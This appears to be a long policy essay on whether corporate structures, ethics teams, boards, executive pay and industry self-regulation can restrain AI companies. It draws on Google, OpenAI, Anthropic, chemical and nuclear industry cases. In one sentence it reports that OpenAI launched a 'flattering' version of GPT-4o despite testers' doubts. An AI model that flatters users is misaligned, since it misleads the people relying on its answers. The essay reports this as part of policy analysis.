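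This is a good defence of moral philosophy, but it leaves open whether a particular ethics office is worth having, since a company can employ excellent philosophers and ignore them. Harcourt (2026) adds in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can become a way to hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. That may be true of viewers who demand endless entertainment, but it does not reduce the company's responsibility for what it builds.

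Ali and colleagues also find the charge of ethics washing too simple, because ethics workers did sometimes change products. The results were inconsistent and depended on individuals, which is hard to explain if the effort was just for show. Unlike ethics washing, which is a claim about motives, decoupling describes a result that can occur even if everybody is sincere. An executive may sincerely want an ethics office and still side with the product team every time a launch is at stake. Outsiders seldom know the motive, but they can look at what a company does when following its principles would reduce its profits.

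### Google's principles under pressure

Google has faced that test repeatedly. In 2018, journalists revealed that it was helping the US Department of Defense develop software to analyse drone footage through a programme called Project Maven. The original contract may have been small, but according to Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, the project gave Google a chance to win billions of dollars in later defence contracts.

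More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Within a week, Pichai published AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

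The employees had no right to decide either matter, but they were expensive to replace and the press was paying attention. The protest changed Google's conduct much more than it limited the Pentagon. Pichai said Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and Project Maven continued with other contractors. But in October 2018, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

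In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI. The council had no power over Google's products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The protest led Google to dissolve the council little more than a week after announcing it.

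The next dispute involved Google's own ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its Ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. In late 2020, managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Thousands of employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest, and Pichai apologised for the way her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google. But Gebru did not return, and in February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

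Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk that ethics workers take, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. Seeing what happened to a prominent researcher can deter others without any explicit threat from the company. In 2024 Google also fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Staff could still protest, but they had now seen that they could lose their jobs for it.

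In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These promises leave more to judgement than a ban on weapons does, and an internal review board can no longer reject a weapons project simply by pointing to the list.

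The pledges had lasted six years and eight months, which is a substantial achievement for a protest by people with no formal authority. Employees could appeal to the pledges throughout that time, but Google's leaders had made them and could withdraw them without asking staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the pledges. A union could give staff a more lasting way to bargain than a petition, though it would not automatically give them a say over which products Google sells.

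### When the specialists leave

A company can also get rid of an ethics or safety team. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but kept a separate office that sets policy on responsible AI. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Less than a year earlier, it had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

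A company that closes an ethics team may move the staff elsewhere, so the team's work does not always end. But the closure shows how little protection the staff have. Several people lost their jobs shortly before or after being interviewed for Ahlawat and colleagues' study. One volunteer had informally taken over some of the work of a senior ethics employee the company had laid off.

Others leave by choice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply. By early October, according to *Digital Market Reports*, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and described its culture as "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening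 its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

An employee who resigns can inform the public and deprive the company of a skilled worker. They also escape some of the pressures of the job, though they may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop thought outsiders could often press a company more freely than employees who feared retaliation. If safety staff mainly reassure the public without changing what the company does, their resignations remove that reassurance.

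There is also a good case for staying. Outsiders may not learn about a dangerous product until after its launch, but an employee can raise the problem while it is still easy to fix. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff gained influence during crises, which they could use only if they were still at the company. Rakova and colleagues draw on research about "tempered radicals", employees who change their organisations through small, persistent steps. If such people leave, their replacements may be less concerned about safety, or the company may not replace them.

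Employees can also share the fear and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The value of staying depends mostly on what the person can decide. An employee with the right to hold back an unsafe model loses that power by leaving, while one whose reports the company regularly ignores loses much less and may achieve more by resigning publicly. No study has compared what happens to products when safety staff leave and when they stay.

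### What gives ethics staff influence?

The interview studies reach broadly similar conclusions about what ethics staff need, but they do not test those conclusions. They rely on interviewees' accounts of what had helped or obstructed their work, and a company that already cared about ethics would be more likely both to give its ethics staff power and to listen to them.

A reporting line to a senior executive helps when two teams disagree. Ahlawat and colleagues found that sympathetic leaders secured money and staff for ethics work and sometimes backed it against product team leaders. But support that depends on one executive can end when that person leaves or profits fall. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about the best reporting line, and the studies don't show which is best. A sensible minimum is that ethics staff should not report to the manager whose launch they may have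 to delay.

Ethics teams need their own budget. Ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for a new dataset or for relabeling data, so a product team could block the work by not paying for it. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend giving ethics teams their own engineers, who can build a remedy without waiting for the product team to find time.

Early access to a project makes problems easier to fix. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the idea stage, because they could still influence the project's direction. But early access does not determine what happens if the team still prefers the endless feed.

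Stopping a profitable product requires the power to block it and a clear rule about who can overrule that decision. Meta banned cosmetic surgery filters until its chief executive decided to end the ban, and Google kept a list of prohibited applications until its leaders removed it. A company could at least track such decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a product that fails a fairness threshold. If the video company kept a similar count for its sleep measure, it would soon know whether its review board was deciding anything. Executives could still ignore the count, or even abolish the board, unless the company's directors or the law prevented them.

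## Can a company's legal form, board or executive pay protect a social purpose?

A company's directors appoint and dismiss its chief executive, so they could give a review board real power over launches. The short-video company's board might accept $5.8 million from the pausing feed instead of $9 million from the endless one. That decision depends partly on what the law lets directors consider, and probably more on who can replace the directors.

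### What directors may consider

Most large US companies are registered in Delaware, where the directors of an ordinary corporation must serve the company and its shareholders. This duty restricts directors less than people often suppose, because under the "business judgment rule" courts do not second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake in it. The video company's directors could choose the pausing feed and explain that it protects the brand, even if the forecasts are doubtful.

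The directors would be in more trouble if they admitted that the pause was bad for shareholders but said they wanted it anyway. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the directors who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site. They had adopted a defence against a minority shareholder, eBay, partly to preserve the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for shareholders.

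The law is strictest when a company is up for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

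James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use directors' duty to shareholders to challenge harm outside the company. He argued that most investors hold diversified portfolios, so they lose when Meta profits by damaging the rest of the economy. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that particular company, whatever else they own.

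### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

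If the video company were a PBC, its directors could choose the pausing feed and say openly that it would cost money. They could also choose the endless feed, because the law does not set how much weight each interest should get. In the worked example, the pausing feed is the better choice if a dollar of harm to strangers is valued at more than about 17 cents of profit. A board that valued it at 10 cents could choose the endless feed and still say that it had balanced the interests.

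A court would be unlikely to overturn the directors' balance between profit and public benefit. Delaware law protects that balance if the directors are informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's flotation price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which an investment fund could easily hold. The parents of a sleepless teenager cannot sue under this law unless they are also large shareholders. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require an outside body to check the report.

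The people with the right to enforce the purpose are mostly those who would pay for it. Some investors care about more than returns, and the directors of a public benefit corporation are much better protected than Craigslist's were if someone sues them for being too generous. The legal form therefore helps directors who already want to protect the public, but does little to make other directors do so.

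There is little precedent for public benefit corporations as large as Anthropic or OpenAI. The listed ones that ABC News mentions, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

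OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. The company advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On paper, OpenAI's board had more freedom to sacrifice profit than the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. No shareholder could vote to stop it. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also held equity they would soon have a chance to sell at a high price. Altman was back four days after the dismissal, and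 most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The structure enabled the board to carry out the dismissal, but people outside it forced a reversal. A board can have the right to decide and still be unable to use it if the staff and computing power can go elsewhere. The directors also gave employees very little explanation, which made it harder to win their support. A board with a clearer case might have held out for longer.

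The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The evidence is therefore weak for the common description of the episode as a fight between safety and profit. The episode shows how fragile the board's control was, but not what would have happened if the directors had tried to stop a dangerous product.

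### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would be a wealthy shareholder. Former employees and charities objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could intervene because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

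It completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC, OpenAI Group, while Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. In return for not opposing the plan, the attorneys general obtained further conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
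- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but only observes the company's.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

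The first condition goes well beyond ordinary PBC law because it removes the balancing for decisions that concern safety. In the worked example, the directors are not allowed to count the $9 million. But someone still has to decide which decisions concern safety. A model that could help to build a weapon clearly raises a safety question, but a feature that keeps people chatting late into the night might reach the board as a matter of product design, and the directors could then weigh the revenue again.

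The foundation's independence is also limited. At first, every foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board too, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. The foundation's stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, funds its charitable work. Halting a release might lower the value of that stake, which gives the foundation a financial reason to hope that the model is safe.

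OpenAI was still a PBC in late 2026. The committee is the part of its structure that comes closest to a review board that management cannot overrule. However, it can exercise its powers in private, so if it never stops a model, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it had no reason to or was afraid to. The earlier nonprofit board had full legal control in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

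The foundation kept control of OpenAI because of public officials more than because of the company's directors or executives. These officials had a legal duty to protect the charity and could take OpenAI to court. No official has the same role for a company that starts out as a PBC.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic started as a PBC and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to protect its purpose. The trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The fifth seat was empty.

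The trustees' power to replace directors is serious because a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, but it is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was unsafe, they could advise the board, or replace directors and hope that the new ones acted in time.

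The trust also has to fill its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so if the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have won because he was entitled to break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how someone might change or dissolve the trust.

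Before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, the share follows the public's votes. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not equipped to judge AI safety.

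Unlike these votes, one of the founders' promises could prevent some conflicts from arising. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that they committed to keeping advertising out of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because advertising revenue would create pressure to maximise engagement. If the video company had no advertisers, an hour of lost viewing would cost it much less, and its team would have fewer conflicts to take to the board. But the promise is a statement of intent in a letter, and the founders could change their minds.

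### A safety policy that its authors could rewrite

Anthropic's safety policy tested whether the trust would hold the company to a costly promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It revised the policy several times. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that required stricter security, it narrowed the range of attackers that this security had to withstand.

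The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is the same collective action problem as in the example of the two video companies. Kaplan may have been right that a lone pause would achieve little, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise that lapses when competition gets tougher offers little protection when people need it.

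Under the policy's rules, the board had to approve such changes and consult the trust, but the trust could not veto them. The directors it had elected did not prevent the change, and they may have thought the new policy was better. Whatever their reasons, the structure left the board free to decide.

### The six-week delay

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several "voluntary and unilateral" steps. One was to delay the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January.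 Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate a much smaller gain to the public. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress toward those capabilities does too.

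Both assessments can be correct, because a company may lose several weeks on its next product while the world gains a few days. The forecast also leaves out part of what Anthropic wanted. A model that is harder to steal and better behaved could be worth more than those few days.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's steps, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. In the forecasting model, keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

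Anthropic's delay of a training run is better explained by its executives' own choice than by the company's structure. Amodei attributes the decision to the company and does not mention any instruction from the trust. The S-1 also gave little hint of the delay. In October, Mowshowitz read the filing as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry. A month later, with the same legal form, the company delayed a training run on its own.

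The structure did make that choice safer. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and shareholders who disliked it could sell but could not vote Amodei out. The founders' letter had warned them that the company might move more slowly for safety. But an ordinary corporation gives its chief executive similar protection when its founder holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has this protection at Meta, and he used his authority there to bring back the cosmetic surgery filters.

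Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. The training delay partly answers this criticism, since Anthropic lost some of its lead. But the delay was brief, and Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors apply a harder test by asking whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

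### Companies that foundations own

Europe has had companies controlled by nonprofits for much longer. In Denmark, foundations hold most of the votes in several of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The founder has usually given the shares to the foundation permanently, and no outside investor can buy control without the foundation's consent.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies with different kinds of owner. Foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that they also had better reputations and were more stable employers. Freedom from impatient shareholders does seem to change how a company behaves. However, the comparison cannot fully separate the foundation's effect from the founder's,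 since a person who gives away a company may have built an unusually cautious one.

Patience is also different from concern about external harm. If profit and the teenagers' interests conflict only in the short run, patience can settle the matter in their favour, but it would not help them if the endless feed also earned more in the long run. Many foundations pursue their charitable purpose by giving away dividends, and leave the company to earn them. The Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research with money from beer, but its ownership does not make the beer less harmful.

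Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can be a forceful owner. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation demanded a new board. The chair and the other independent directors stepped down, and a former chief executive of the company took over as chair. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation succeeded, but it intervened to make the company more competitive. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust have similar powers, and how they use them will depend on what the people in charge regard as failure.

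### Paying executives for social results

A board could also change executive pay without changing the company's ownership. Suppose the video company's chief executive receives 1% of its annual profit. The executive would then earn $90,000 from the endless feed and $58,000 from the pausing feed, so a bonus of more than $32,000 for protecting teenagers' sleep would make the pausing feed pay more.

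Some evidence suggests that such bonuses work. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that large US companies reduced their emissions, produced more environmental patents and rose in value after adding social or environmental criteria to executive pay. The rise in value suggests that many of these improvements also paid for themselves, so the study provides less evidence about bonuses for measures that lose money.

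*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) is much more sceptical. It examined pay disclosures from the large US companies in the S&P 100 index, about half of which used environmental, social or governance targets. These targets covered only a few groups, and only a few aspects of their welfare. Bebchuk and Tallarita use Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to warn that rewarding these aspects could leave people worse off overall. For instance, a bonus tied to teenagers' sleep might lead a company to neglect bullying.

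Their other objection is that outsiders could almost never tell whether the targets were demanding. Executives have a strong interest in easy ones, and a vague social target is a convenient way to raise their pay. Badawi and Bartlett found that only 2% of the companies with these targets reported missing all of them, while 22% missed all of their financial targets. Companies may be better at meeting social goals, but it seems more likely that many of the goals were easy.

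After serious security failures, Microsoft announced in 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses. This is a clearer commitment than most, but Microsoft's owners had a commercial reason to support it because customers pay for secure software. The video company's owners, by contrast, would lose $3.2 million a year by rewarding executives for protecting users' sleep. Boards set bonuses to match their own priorities, so a board that wants the endless feed has no reason to offer such a bonus.

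### When shareholders ask for safety

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but in the United States most of these are advisory, and founders often hold enough votes to defeat them. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes. In 2024 a proposal asking Meta to report on whether it was reducing harm to children won less than a fifth of all votes, although its supporters calculated that more than half of the votes outside management's control favoured it.

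If every public shareholder at Anthropic voted for a safety proposal and the founders voted against it, the proposal would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

Giving every share an equal vote would not necessarily help. Apple has no controlling founder, but in 2024 its shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on its use of AI, with a little over a third in favour. Outside investors might also have opposed Anthropic's delay. Founder control makes a company's conduct depend on a few people's values, for better or worse, while dispersed shareholders are more predictably interested in returns.

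### Seats for the people affected

Scherer and Voegtlin (2020), in *Corporate Governance for Responsible Innovation*, take the perspective of the people affected by innovation. They ask which forms of corporate governance encourage responsible innovation, which they say should avoid harm and do good. They think a system built mainly to protect shareholders from careless managers does this poorly. They favour governance in which companies deliberate with outsiders and revise their decisions as they learn more. This resembles the inclusion and responsiveness that Stilgoe and his co-authors described, but applied at the top of the company rather than in the project team.

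OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust only partly meet this standard. Both reduce investors' power, but neither gives users or other affected people a right to choose a director. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. But Scherer and Voegtlin's argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether companies with more inclusive boards make less harmful products.

The closest large experiment is a 1994 reform in Germany, where the law gives workers a share of the board seats in many companies. The reform removed this requirement for some newly founded companies. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Companies with worker directors built up more capital, although critics had feared that such directors would drive away investment. But worker directors had little or no effect on wages, the issue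 on which workers have the most obvious reason to press.

Workers held a third of the seats in these companies, so the shareholders' directors could always outvote them. Parents with two of the seven seats on the video company's board could be outvoted too. They would hear about the loss of sleep before the launch and could make the other five directors explain themselves, but those five could still choose the endless feed.

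## Do voluntary commitments by an industry hold without sanctions?

Even a board that wants the pausing feed may reject it if viewers will move to a rival app. If every video company introduced the pause at once, none would lose viewers to the others. Companies try to achieve this through industry commitments, in which they agree on common rules, usually through a trade association or at a government's request.

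### Why companies commit together, and how it goes wrong

Competition and a shared reputation both give companies reason to act together. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. If the public links one video app to a teenager's death, parents and legislators may turn against all video apps. This helps to explain a finding from Nash's research on trade associations. Associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government regard as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, even though burdensome rules should drive members away, since companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it.

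A company can exploit a voluntary agreement by refusing to sign it, or by signing and only pretending to comply. Either way, it benefits from other companies' restraint, as the video company would if it dropped the pause while its rival kept it.

The agreement may also attract companies with poor records, since they have the most to gain from a respectable label. If the association cannot keep them out or check what they do, outsiders can no longer learn anything from the label. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe this as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all the companies have adopted the same code, they look alike. After an accident, a careless member can also point to the code as proof that it followed accepted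 practice.

Some more optimistic scholars argue that an agreement without penalties can still work if executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, if new norms take hold inside companies, or if members teach each other better methods. The chemical industry provided a good test of these ideas.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

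The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. Members had to work continually on reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

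US factories have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government since 1987, so King and Lenox could compare members' emissions with those of non-members. Their data cover 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of methanol, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated the emissions to expect from a facility of a given size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

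E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

where s is the facility's size and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated from the data. A facility whose actual emissions, E, were above E* was dirtier than its peers. Averaging this difference over a company's facilities, with more weight on the larger ones, gave a score for the company, and King and Lenox tracked how the score changed from year to year.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant in a second test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies that the data did not capture. However, that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

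The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990 among non-members, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the companies outside it.

It is less clear that polluters joined to get the label. The association enrolled all its existing members, so many of the dirtier companies already belonged before the programme began, and King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look worse by comparison.

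Later research supports the main result, with an important exception for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Their companion study found that participation reduced industrial accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Members therefore had much more reason to learn from each other about preventing explosions than to cut emissions.

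King and Lenox also contrast the chemical companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch. The fishermen suffer directly if the fish run out, whereas the chemical companies had come together to rescue their reputation, which a trade association can also do by changing what people think of the industry without reducing pollution.

The association later tightened the programme. In 2002 its spokesman told Duke University's student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later said that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and give members a forum for revising the rules (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise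 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

### Promises that someone is watching

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had committed to self-policing went on to comply better with the law.

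Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Monitoring competitors probably helps because a company loses less by being careful when its rivals have to be careful too.

Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel think that heavy-handed threats can undermine a company's own motivation to behave well. Another possible explanation is that regulators threatened the companies that were least willing to change. Neither explanation means that penalties are useless. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky quotes another scholar who says there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance. Short told Ruvinsky that activists could also provide surveillance.

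Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to keep their promise. Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. But the improvement was clear only at facilities that already had clean records, so voluntary commitments seem least effective for the companies that most need to change.

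The same study found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had promised to police themselves. This saves public money when the promise is sincere, but it removes some of the surveillance that helps make companies keep their promises. A regulator would do better to wait until a company has built a clean record before relaxing its scrutiny. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

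### How nuclear operators came to police each other

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with a large part in transforming the safety of American nuclear plants. No law required the companies to create it, but INPO had several sources of pressure that Responsible Care lacked.

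The most distinctive was inspection by peers, in which INPO sent teams of experienced plant operators into every US nuclear plant. The commentator Jack Devanney, who is scathing about government inspectors, says these teams knew where to look for problems. They reported confidentially, which made it easier for staff to be frank, but chief executives had to explain bad results to each other at closed meetings. One executive told the Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately".

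When INPO was starting work with an annual budget of $11 million, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reported plans to make access to insurance depend on following INPO's recommendations. According to Devanney, it would now be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that was not an INPO member.

Reactor owners also insure each other to some extent. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own liability insurance. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly. But the contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor at the time, so the owners probably had more to fear from a second accident that turned the public against nuclear power altogether.

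The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, stood behind INPO. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from peers had much more effect once a regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the plant for years, but the plant's managers took little notice. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

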